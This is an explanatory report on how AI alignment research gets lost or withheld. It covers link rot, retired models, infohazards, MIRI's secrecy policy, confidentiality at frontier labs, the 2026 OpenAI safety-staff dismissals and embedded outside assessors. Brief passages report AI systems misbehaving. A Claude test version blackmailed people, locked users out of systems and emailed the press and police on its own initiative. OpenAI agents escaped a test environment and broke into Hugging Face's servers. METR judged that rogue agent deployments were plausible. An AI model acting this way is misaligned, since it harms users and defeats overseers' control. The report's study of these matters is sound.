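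Researchers have also published many of their negative findings as posts. Examples include Google DeepMind's disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, Max Harms's criticism of his own plan for corrigible AI, and David Matolcsi's list of obstacles at ARC. A conference might have rejected all three for lacking a new method. If the researchers had waited until they had a new method, the warnings might never have appeared.

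Peer review doesn't guarantee that someone has checked the details, either. Reviewers at ICLR accepted *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and only outsiders with the code discovered the 482-token limit. Transformer reports that some overworked reviewers now pass the job to ChatGPT, a practice that ICML, another large conference, has publicly condemned.

Writing for reviewers can improve a record even if the reviewers miss things. A commenter who writes for both forums and peer reviewers said that reviewed work demands clearer thinking, and that reviewers would quickly reject some forum research as half-finished or already done. The commenter had helped turn forum material into two arXiv papers, and thought the large amount of rewriting both required was clearly worthwhile.

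Forum users disagree about how easy it is to get forum posts onto arXiv. Some believe that its moderators don't want them, but someone who wrote a guide to submitting them replied that the rejected posts had mostly been hasty conversions. Moderators can also change their rules, which a field with its own forum doesn't have to worry about. SocArXiv, a social science server separate from arXiv, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 because its moderators had too many to handle, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

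Another commenter proposed hiring one editor to convert the best posts into papers, so that researchers wouldn't each have to learn the formatting rules. This could work well for a team about to close, because its members could spend their last weeks answering the editor's questions. The editor would also notice some of the gaps that a stranger would.

### Links and indexes that disappear

A post can survive while the pages it links to vanish. The best general estimate of how often pages vanish comes from the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024). In October 2023, Pew tested a sample of almost a million web pages that had existed at some time between 2013 and 2023. A quarter of them no longer worked, and the figure was 38% for pages from 2013.

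Web pages seem to disappear fastest early on. Pew's figure of 38% lost in ten years works out to about 4.7% a year at a constant rate (0.62^(1/10) ≈ 0.953), but 8% of the pages from 2023 had already gone by that October. At Pew's rate, a post with 20 links would have about eight dead ones after a decade.

Alignment research may do better than this, because many of its links lead to arXiv or large code-hosting sites, which are more stable than ordinary websites. Pew also counted a page as gone if it no longer worked at its original address, even if the Internet Archive had a copy, as it does of FHI's old site. But a working link may lead to different content, such as a code repository that has changed completely since the author linked to it.

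Papers with Code was a website that matched machine learning papers with the code that implemented them and listed the best scores on thousands of tests. Meta, which ran it, shut it down in July 2025. Hugging Face offered a page of currently popular papers as a replacement, which helps people follow new research but is much less useful for finding the code behind an old paper.

Most of the material survived. The papers and code had always been on other sites, and people can still download the website's data files, including its links between papers and code and its tables of scores. Those files stop in 2025, and nobody corrects them. A successor can still use them to find the code for a 2021 paper, but they won't show whether its authors have since moved it.

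### Results on models that no longer run

The company behind a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders send questions to the model over the internet. Once the company withdraws the model, nobody outside can repeat a paper's experiments on it, even if the paper and all of the original code and prompts are archived.

Suppose a team finds that a model flatters users in 30% of its answers to 200 test questions, and then the team disbands. A year later, when the model is no longer available, another researcher runs the same questions on its replacement and gets 12%. The new model may flatter people less, the researcher may have set up the test incorrectly, or the original figure may have been wrong. Running the test on the old model would separate these explanations. If the team saved the old model's answers, the researcher can score them again to check the 30% figure, but can't reword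 a question to see whether the result depended on the phrasing.

In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early code-writing model distinct from the company's later coding product of the same name. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After researchers objected, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to them through a special access programme. This helped people in the middle of a project, but access still depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep running an old model.

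In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that researchers can still learn from old models. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep a record of the answers.

Preserving retired models prevents the worst outcome, permanent loss, since nobody can rebuild a deleted model exactly, even with the same data and code. Anthropic's own staff can return to a retired model when they have better tools. They could, for instance, repeat the unsuccessful production trial of the agents' weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 and test whether the one-word answers caused the failure.

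The promise changes little for everyone else until Anthropic grants access. The company did not commit to keeping retired models available to the public, though it was considering this for some of them. A researcher elsewhere who continues the work would have to ask Anthropic to reopen the model or run the experiment. Even then, the weights aren't enough to repeat every result. If the original team used a chatbot on a website, its answers also depended on hidden instructions and filters that Anthropic may have changed many times, so the company would need to have kept those too.

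The promise also ends if the company shuts down. Anyone can store a copy of an open model, so the Darmstadt team could repeat a 2023 experiment on GPT-2 without asking OpenAI for anything.

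## Reasons for secrecy, and MIRI's policy of not publishing

Some research never reaches a forum or an archive because the researchers keep it private. Companies often do this for commercial reasons, but researchers with nothing to sell have also withheld work because they thought publishing it would be dangerous or waste their time.

Alignment researchers call dangerous knowledge an information hazard, or infohazard. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, points out that people use the word to mean either information that harms whoever hears it or information that makes a collective disaster more likely if it spreads. Conjecture's policy mainly covers ideas that would help people build AGI sooner, which the company expects some of its staff to come across while doing alignment research.

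### Speeding up dangerous systems

The argument about capabilities runs like this:

1. To align an AI system, researchers need to understand how it reasons.
2. The same understanding may help someone build a more powerful system.
3. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which insights will do so.
4. Nobody can take back an idea after publishing it.
5. Researchers should therefore keep an idea private until they know where it leads.

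Soares, who then ran MIRI, illustrates the third step with two pieces of mathematics (Soares 2018). Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. People can use it to work out how large their rounding errors might be, but it can't speed up their calculations, so its inventors could safely have published it. Probability theory isn't enough on its own to recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. A theory of alignment might resemble either one, and it could take years to find out which.

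Secrecy also keeps the idea from other safety researchers, and it works only until someone else has the same idea. If another group would find it in two years, keeping it private delays any harm by two years at most, and may delay outside safety researchers by just as long. The argument for secrecy therefore holds only if the idea would help the people building powerful systems more than the people trying to make them safe. Soares also accepts that a new theory matters less to capabilities if ordinary deep learning is already close to AGI, since there would be little time for anyone to apply it.

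RLHF is the hardest case for both sides. Its developers wanted a way to give AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. It also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for, which attracted money for building stronger ones. Someone who applied the argument for secrecy strictly would have withheld it. Companies might then have made useful chatbots by fine-tuning on example answers alone, so the delay could have been short, and outsiders would have had no public method to examine for problems such as reward hacking. Sorting results into "safety" and "capability" doesn't help here, because a model that follows instructions is both easier to control and more useful.

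### Helping people misuse models

Suppose a team finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. Publishing the prompt does harm if an attacker who lacked that detail reads it and uses it before the developer can fix the weakness. The forum post *We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists malicious and careless readers as separate risks, and treats practical details as a different hazard from the original idea. It also warns that harmless information can become dangerous as technology improves.

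Details and ideas carry different risks, so a team can release some of its work and hold back the rest. If the team closes, its choice of what to release greatly affects how much its successors have to work with.

| Approach | What it guards against | What a successor can get |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer, then publish after a fix | Attacks in the meantime | Everything, if someone is left to publish it |
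| Release in stages | Misuse that shows up at an early stage | Whatever the team had released by then |
| Share with selected readers | Access by strangers | Everything, but only through those readers |
| Publish the result without the method | Easy copying | Knowledge that it can be done |
| Keep everything internal | All of these, unless someone leaks it | Nothing |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version. Other people began rebuilding the largest version before OpenAI released it, so the delay's effect depended partly on whether they held back their own copies.

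When a write-up leaves out the method, readers can neither check the result nor use it, a problem Collins's laser builders also faced. Leaving out the method also protects less than it seems to, because knowing that something is possible helps attackers as well as later researchers.

Sharing research with selected readers preserves more of it than keeping it entirely private. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes a central organisation where the best researchers would share their work with each other but not with outsiders. Its author thought MIRI could have been this organisation but had fallen short. Keeping the work inside one organisation also means it could disappear if that organisation closed.

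### Saving time and thinking freely

Soares also argues that early research isn't worth explaining. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares had repeatedly met people who had read MIRI's papers but deeply misunderstood the reasons for them, and concluded that these readers weren't getting much from the explanations.

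But Maxwell could condense Faraday's notes into equations only because he could read them. A team that expects to finish its own theory can keep its notes private, but if it may close first, it is relying on someone else to finish the work from those notes. One reader, commenting on *On MIRI's new research directions*, suggested posting rough notes online when a formal paper would take too long, because dedicated people would read them anyway. Writing can also help the researchers themselves. Soares says that writing the paper on logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, cleared up some of its authors' confusion.

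The more unusual argument for secrecy is that it lets researchers consider ideas they would otherwise avoid. According to Soares, researchers at MIRI shied away from ideas whose possible dangers they hadn't yet worked out. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. A commenter saw the same problem in biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they inspire one.

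These are people's impressions of their own thinking, and nobody seems to have compared the results of open and closed retreats. The impressions also support a private period more than permanent secrecy. A team could promise its members a year of privacy and then review its work.

### Keeping text out of training data

Developers train language models on web text, including alignment research. If a safety test and its answers are online, a later model may learn the answers and pass without being any safer. A post explaining how a model could fool a monitor might teach a later model to do it, and many confident predictions that AI will betray people might influence how a model expects an AI to behave.

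Alex Turner, who has written about this last risk, doesn't think pessimists should stop sharing their opinions, and doubts their silence would make a difference when models train on trillions of tokens. A thousand posts of 5,000 tokens each would make up 0.00005% of a 10-trillion-token training set. But if only 20 public documents describe a particular monitor, they contain nearly everything a model could learn about it from the web, even though their share of the training set is tiny.

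Authors can often keep material out of training data without hiding it from people. They can put test answers in a password-protected file, or add an unusual string of characters that marks a page for developers to exclude from training. The string works only if developers check for it. It also makes the page slightly harder for AI successors to use, because a model that never trained on the page has to find it by searching.

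### How MIRI's policy worked

In 2017 MIRI started a second research programme alongside agent foundations, and in November 2018 Soares announced that it would keep most new results internal. Releasing a result would require an explicit decision, usually because staff expected a specific safety benefit. They could also share results with a few trusted groups. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent group of its kind to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it "generates data" about the consequences.

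In the withheld programme, MIRI aimed to find a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Networks trained this way are hard to understand, so MIRI wanted a method that was transparent from the start. The staff also looked for kinds of reasoning that people could follow directly, and built software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell. Soares described these themes but kept the technical details private.

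Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and raise money. Other safety researchers would learn less from MIRI, and keeping secrets would take effort. Even so, Soares predicted that the policy would speed up the research considerably overall.

Some readers of the announcement worried about how the policy would affect people outside MIRI. One was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do, and feared spending years duplicating insights MIRI already had. Another pointed out that future recruits prepare by reading an organisation's current work. A more hopeful commenter argued that separate teams may notice different flaws, so independent work has some value even when it overlaps.

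### What MIRI reported afterwards

An early effect of MIRI's policy was that outsiders lost one way of checking its progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress the work published in 2018 would represent in five areas. MIRI's review of that year reported that the published work fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in the other two. But more of the work had stayed private than he expected, so the results were a poor measure of how well the research was going. MIRI then stopped making such predictions because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose.

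Recruitment and fundraising went better than Soares's list of drawbacks might suggest. MIRI added three research staff in 2018, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett. It raised just over $5.1 million that year and about $6.4 million in 2020, though it might have raised more if donors could have seen the work.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main work, partly because progress was too slow. Some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the research, and others were exploring something else.

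The same update listed two pieces of public work as MIRI's most interesting of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Standard theory gives an agent fixed inputs and outputs. A Cartesian frame instead starts from a table where each row is something the agent might do, each column is a way the rest of the world might be, and each cell is the world that results. The same worlds can fill many tables. One table might treat a company as the agent, while another treats a single employee as the agent and their colleagues as part of the environment.

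The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with reasoners who may not have considered the true explanation at all. In simplified form, the reasoner keeps a whole set P of probability distributions and picks the action a with the best worst case:

choose a to maximise min over p in P of E_p[U(a)]

Suppose a walker thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 60%, and judges each choice by its lowest expected value in that range. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its lowest expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, at a 60% chance of rain. The walker therefore takes the umbrella. An ordinary Bayesian who had settled on a 30% chance of rain would expect 7 from leaving it, and would go without.

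Outsiders can study, criticise or extend both of these using the published definitions and proofs, but they can't do the same with the research that had been MIRI's largest focus for the previous few years.

### What has come out since

No detailed technical account of the withheld programme seems to have appeared. MIRI (2024) reported that it had supported the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, while writing up many of its background views. Those write-ups explain why MIRI's leaders were so pessimistic about alignment, but not what the programme tried. MIRI (2024) later confirmed that it had been scaling back alignment research since late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public communication and governance in 2023. By its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) was presenting governance research and a book as its recent output, and alignment papers as work donors had funded in the past.

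The researchers' later careers don't obviously continue the programme either. Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on research and outreach at MIRI, became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an independent alignment group. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as the leader of Redwood's interpretability research. Kmett became head of software at the chip company Groq, hoping to make AI hardware more useful for "the kinds of things I think we can actually reason about". That sounds like MIRI's interest in transparent software, but it isn't a search for a new training method. MIRI still had newer researchers, such as Thomas Kwa, who was there from September 2022 to September 2023, according to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). Former staff may have used what they learned in ways that outsiders can't recognise because they don't know what to look for.

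One result may have been lost. In 2018 Soares mentioned having found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about trusting a smarter successor. Soares wrote that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI still listed it as forthcoming the following year, and it doesn't seem to have come out. Abram Demski, a former colleague of Soares who was still working on tiling agents in 2025, may know the solution or may be working on a harder version, but a newcomer to the problem would have no way to tell whether either is true.

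### What outsiders can learn from the failure

Soares said the research might have failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. A successor should try again in the first case, bring more time or people in the second, and drop the approach in the third. MIRI would have been about equally likely to make the announcement in each case, so it hardly helps a successor choose among these responses. Google DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders was far more useful for making this kind of choice.

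MIRI's notes might help a successor decide between the reasons, even if MIRI's own leaders couldn't. A log showing that the software never worked properly would be evidence for the first reason, while a series of well-built experiments that all failed at the same point would be evidence for the third.

By Soares's reasoning, the case for keeping those notes private has probably weakened. The approach largely failed, and new theory has less chance of speeding up AI if AGI is near. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years. But under a policy of secrecy by default, old research stays private until someone decides to release it. Someone would first have to read the notes, check them for danger and explain them, and this work is hard to justify when the organisation has moved on.

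The case provides much less evidence about whether secrecy slows research. MIRI adopted the policy about a year after starting the new programme, while it was trying to hire quickly, so comparing the years before and after can't separate the effects of these changes. The pandemic also scattered its staff in 2020. Open publication might have brought useful criticism, or the programme might have failed in the same way regardless.

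MIRI also had an unusual aim, to find a new foundation for AI, and Soares guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work. By contrast, when a team tests existing language models, outsiders with similar models may be able to repeat an experiment from a short description, even if the team keeps its code private. MIRI was also unusual in announcing its secrecy policy, giving its reasons and reporting the failure, so a successor at least knows that the research took place and whom to ask about it.

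## Confidentiality at frontier labs: rules, testimony and counts

MIRI announced that it was keeping its research private and explained why. Outsiders usually know less about secrecy at the frontier labs. The labs publish a good deal of alignment research and hold some back, and hardly anyone outside learns that a particular unpublished study exists. They share some of MIRI's safety reasons for secrecy, but they also have competitors and sell products.

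### How a study stays inside a company

Suppose a team at a frontier lab builds a monitor, a second model that reads a chatbot's reasoning and flags signs of deception. It works well, and the team wants to publish a study of it. Details vary by company, but the study may have to pass through most of these steps.

1. Everyone on the team signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined. What they learn at work stays private unless the company approves its release.
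2. The team writes a draft and leaves out anything it knows the company won't approve, such as how it trained the chatbot.
3. Reviewers from other departments read the draft. They can approve it, ask for cuts or refuse.
4. If the paper might help competitors, the company can impose an embargo, which delays publication for a set time.
5. The paper comes out without the monitor's code or weights, because the code needs internal software and the team trained the monitor on private conversations.
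6. A researcher who later leaves hands back their laptop but still has to keep to the agreement.

| Rule | What the public record loses | What the company can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Everything the company hasn't approved, including informal explanations | Documents, chat logs and staff who can discuss them freely |
| Pre-publication review | Whole papers, or the passages that reviewers dislike | The full draft and the reviewers' comments |
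| Embargo | Nothing permanently, if someone releases the paper at the end | Some months of exclusive use |
| Private code and models | The means to rerun or extend the work | A working system, while someone maintains it |
| Limits on leavers | Failed attempts and reasons that former staff could have described | The same knowledge, if they wrote it down before leaving |

The last column shows what a company can keep, but the company may keep much less. New staff can use a blocked draft only if they know it exists, and after a reorganisation there may be nobody left to tell them.

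An embargo does little harm if the team still exists when it ends. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* came out in December 2023, five months before OpenAI's Superalignment team ended. A six-month embargo would have delayed it until June 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left, and someone else would have had to get it published.

Confidentiality also limits what researchers can take to a new employer. They can use their general skills and anything public, but not the old company's code, data or unpublished results. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner could return to weak-to-strong generalization at Anthropic because OpenAI had published the method, but they couldn't take the preference data on which it had performed worst.

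Some departing employees have also had to promise not to criticise their old employer. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements included such a promise, and that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms soon afterwards. A promise like that would rule out much of what made Sandberg's final report on the Future of Humanity Institute useful, such as its account of what the institute's leaders handled badly.

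Information about how people use deployed models seldom becomes public. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list records that only the companies hold, including logs of users' conversations, safety incident reports and fine-tuning data. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, the systems around a chatbot that catch harmful requests and answers, in a database of more than 9,000. A successor could therefore read a lot about training a safer model but very little about how a company keeps one safe once millions of people use it.

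### Commercial reasons for holding back

A company may keep a safety method private because the method makes its products better than a rival's. Many safety methods also deal with everyday failures, so they can attract customers even if those customers have little reason to pay a company for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, which would hit them whichever company they bought from. The monitor in the example might catch a model planning something dangerous, or one wasting a customer's computing budget on a task nobody requested. The company could advertise the savings and keep the method to itself.

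Makers of self-driving cars seem to have done something similar. Sandhaus and colleagues reported in April 2025 that these companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw the safety lessons they drew from it as a competitive edge.

Scalable oversight research looks for better ways to judge a model's answers, which also help a company train better products. If a company keeps such a method private, outsiders can't tell whether it did so to prevent harm or to protect its market share, and the people who decided may have had both reasons.

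Publishing bad news can also lead to lawsuits, because a log that shows a chatbot manipulating users is as useful to someone suing the company as it is to a researcher. Strauss and colleagues call secrecy about such records an economically rational response to competition and the risk of litigation.

A company that publishes troubling test results may also get bad press that it would have avoided by saying nothing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a test version of Claude had blackmailed people in invented scenarios. When given command-line access and told to take initiative, Claude had also locked users out of systems or emailed the press and police about apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic called this behaviour a concerning extreme, but some readers thought the company was advertising it as a feature, and many news stories treated it as a fault unique to Claude.

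Much unpublished work probably has a duller explanation. The result was a small improvement, or the team moved on before anyone wrote it up.

### What staff have said

The most detailed account of review at OpenAI comes from a former employee who spoke anonymously to Transformer in late 2025. This person remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right, so people avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. A former researcher, possibly the same person, said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its drawbacks.

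Other former staff agree about the direction of change. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, said on leaving in October 2024 that he wanted more freedom to publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. The same year, an unnamed former policy researcher said the process had more and more obstacles and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A requirement to include a solution would exclude most of the negative results that later researchers need.

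The Superalignment team may have been freer to publish than others, as a former member of OpenAI's technical staff recalled that it could mostly publish what it liked. The team's first paper fits this account, since it reported the method's poor results on ChatGPT preference data alongside the good ones. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, also told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that such insulation would be harder to maintain now.

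Transformer's article includes no reply from OpenAI about its review process. The company has sometimes disclosed things that made it look bad. In July 2026 it revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Hugging Face might have gone public anyway, which makes the disclosure weaker evidence of openness.

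The evidence on Google DeepMind comes mainly from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also had to convince several staff members before publishing, the newspaper reported. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Google DeepMind replied that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to wider research.

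The Financial Times interviewed several people, which makes its report a better source than a single anonymous quotation, but it was describing AI research in general. The evidence about safety research is only hearsay. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind, known to its author, who seem to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. However, the company's interpretability team published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders less than a week before the newspaper's report, and that post could have saved competitors the same wasted effort.

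Anthropic's researchers describe fewer obstacles. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff, speaking informally, said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. In 2025 another senior researcher said people were "generally very free to publish things", but teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it. These statements match the company's public position, and Anthropic did publish the Claude tests.

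The contrast between the companies may partly reflect who described them. Most of the people who described OpenAI and Google DeepMind had left, while the two researchers who described Anthropic still worked there. Former staff may be bitter, and current staff may be loyal or careful about what they say. A fair comparison would ask current and former staff of all three companies the same questions.

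Later researchers lose the same information whether lawyers blocked a paper or nobody had time to write it, but the remedies are different. A funder who offered Anthropic's researchers an editor might help them publish several more papers. An editor wouldn't lead to more publications at a company where the communications department has the final say and would refuse even the improved drafts.

### What publication counts can show

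Three counts estimate what the companies publish. In the largest, Strauss and colleagues looked at papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to decide which papers were about safety and reliability.

| | Safety and reliability | All generative AI |
|---|---|---|
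| Universities | 795 | 6,104 |
| Companies | 383 | 2,157 |

Strauss and colleagues report 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439, or about 12%. That total is the sum of all four numbers in the table. If the right-hand column already includes the safety papers, the sum counts them twice, and the total should be 8,261 and the share about 14%.

They also divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, Google DeepMind published 969 papers on generative AI, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. The main database they used, OpenAlex, contained no Anthropic papers, so they had to collect those from the company's website. They did not do the same for Meta. They also left out system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, although these contain many safety results. The count also seems to be missing one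 of OpenAI's best-known papers, which is on training models to follow instructions and has about 13,000 citations.

Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues say the company may have held papers back to protect its competitive position, but they also note that it had changed from a research lab into a company with a major product. The fall was broad, so one company's rules can't explain all of it.

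*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model estimated from the titles alone whether each item was about safety. The share of safety research rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. The author warns that a blog post on a company's front page and a paper in an index differ greatly, and that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams started writing more.

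The third count covers start-ups and comes from a July 2026 preprint co-written by John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research at Stanford University. According to a news report quoted on the blog Roughly Daily, more than half of private AI companies worth over $1 billion had never played a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, and such companies together produced about one in every 1,000 AI papers in 2025. The count omits blog posts, so it misses a lot of alignment research. Many of the companies also sell AI products without doing any alignment research.

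None of these counts can reveal how much the companies withhold, because nobody outside knows how much research they finished. The share of a company's publications that are about safety is

published share = Sp / (Sp + Cq)

Here S is the number of safety studies the company finished, C is the number of other studies it finished, and p and q are the fractions of each that it published. An outsider can count Sp and Cq, but can't work out S, C, p or q from those counts.

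Suppose a company finishes 100 safety studies and 100 others every year. In the first year it publishes 60 of the safety studies and 20 of the others, so safety makes up 75% of its publications and it withholds 120 studies. In the second year it publishes half as many of each kind, 30 and 10. The share is still 75%, but the company withholds 160 studies. In the third year it publishes 60 of each kind, and the share drops to 50%. Someone who looked only at the percentages would think the company was least open in the third year, even though it withheld only 80 studies, the fewest of the three years.

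A total can mislead in the same way, since 60 papers might be most of a small programme's work or a fraction of a large one's. To estimate what is missing, researchers would need to know how many drafts went to review, how many the reviewers refused or cut, and how long the others waited. A company could release those figures once a year without naming any papers. The figures would still leave out projects that staff never started because they expected a refusal.

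### The dismissals at OpenAI

Later researchers use more than published papers. Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers, had far more success with difficult ones when an author answered his questions. Authors' answers depend on what their employers let them tell outsiders, an issue that led to a public dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to conduct an independent review, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News, it also said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement to Fortune,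 the company described a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has not said publicly what the violations were.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and he says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still working out during the investigation.
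- Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but that this didn't happen. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that senior people at OpenAI knew about the work. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

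They also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have had rules it considered clear, and staff in an unprecedented investigation may have honestly believed they were following them. Outsiders can't decide without knowing which rules OpenAI means and what the three shared. The letter is the only real evidence that the dismissals have frightened other staff, and its authors have an obvious interest in saying so.

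Unclear rules could reduce contact with outsiders even if OpenAI's decision was justified. Suppose an outside researcher sends ten questions about a published method, and the company would let an employee answer nine of them. An employee who can't tell which one is forbidden, and could lose their job over it, may not answer any. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company, because employees need to understand the rules to follow them.

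The three also take different things with them. Korbak and Balesni co-wrote a public position paper on monitoring models' reasoning, so other people can continue that argument. Korbak's work on why the newest models had become harder to monitor belongs to OpenAI. Balesni's talks with other companies seem to have produced no public document, so whoever takes them over may have to ask each company what it was willing to accept.

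The people who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI instead signed new agreements with METR and three other organisations, though people disagree about whether it gave them enough access.

### Outside assessors

If a company won't let its staff publish something, it may still let an outside assessor examine it and publish a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public details that METR could disclose, and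 METR wrote a public report on all four.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could have made those deployments very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.

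The companies had other ways to influence what METR published. A company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it, so readers don't know whether any did. The companies could also remove or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it didn't note the removal of some interesting supporting details. To protect its working relationships, it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

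METR's report describes METR's own methods more fully than the companies'. METR explains how it judged whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to go wrong, and another assessor could reuse that structure. A reader who wanted to copy a company's monitoring system would find only the details that the company had allowed METR to publish.

METR also keeps some information confidential, using six levels that range from public to restricted within the organisation (METR, 2026). It eventually publishes much of its methodology, but only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know about a model that a developer hasn't released. They refer to the model by an animal codename and make a separate copy of METR's software that only they can open. METR has good reasons for this, since one careless remark could end its access to a company. But if a small team improves the software during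 an evaluation and then leaves, their colleagues may not be able to see the changes.

#### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four organisations would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms in unusual detail.

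| | METR's report on four companies | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | Six weeks | Four months |
| Control over non-public details | Each company approved its own | OpenAI can request redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor can say about limits | Notes redactions it considers highly relevant | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions |

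Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That version may preserve more than the public report, but only for people the committee allows to read it.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But conversation is often the only way to learn tacit knowledge, such as why a team abandoned a method, and there may be no document to confirm it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers will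 know there is a gap.

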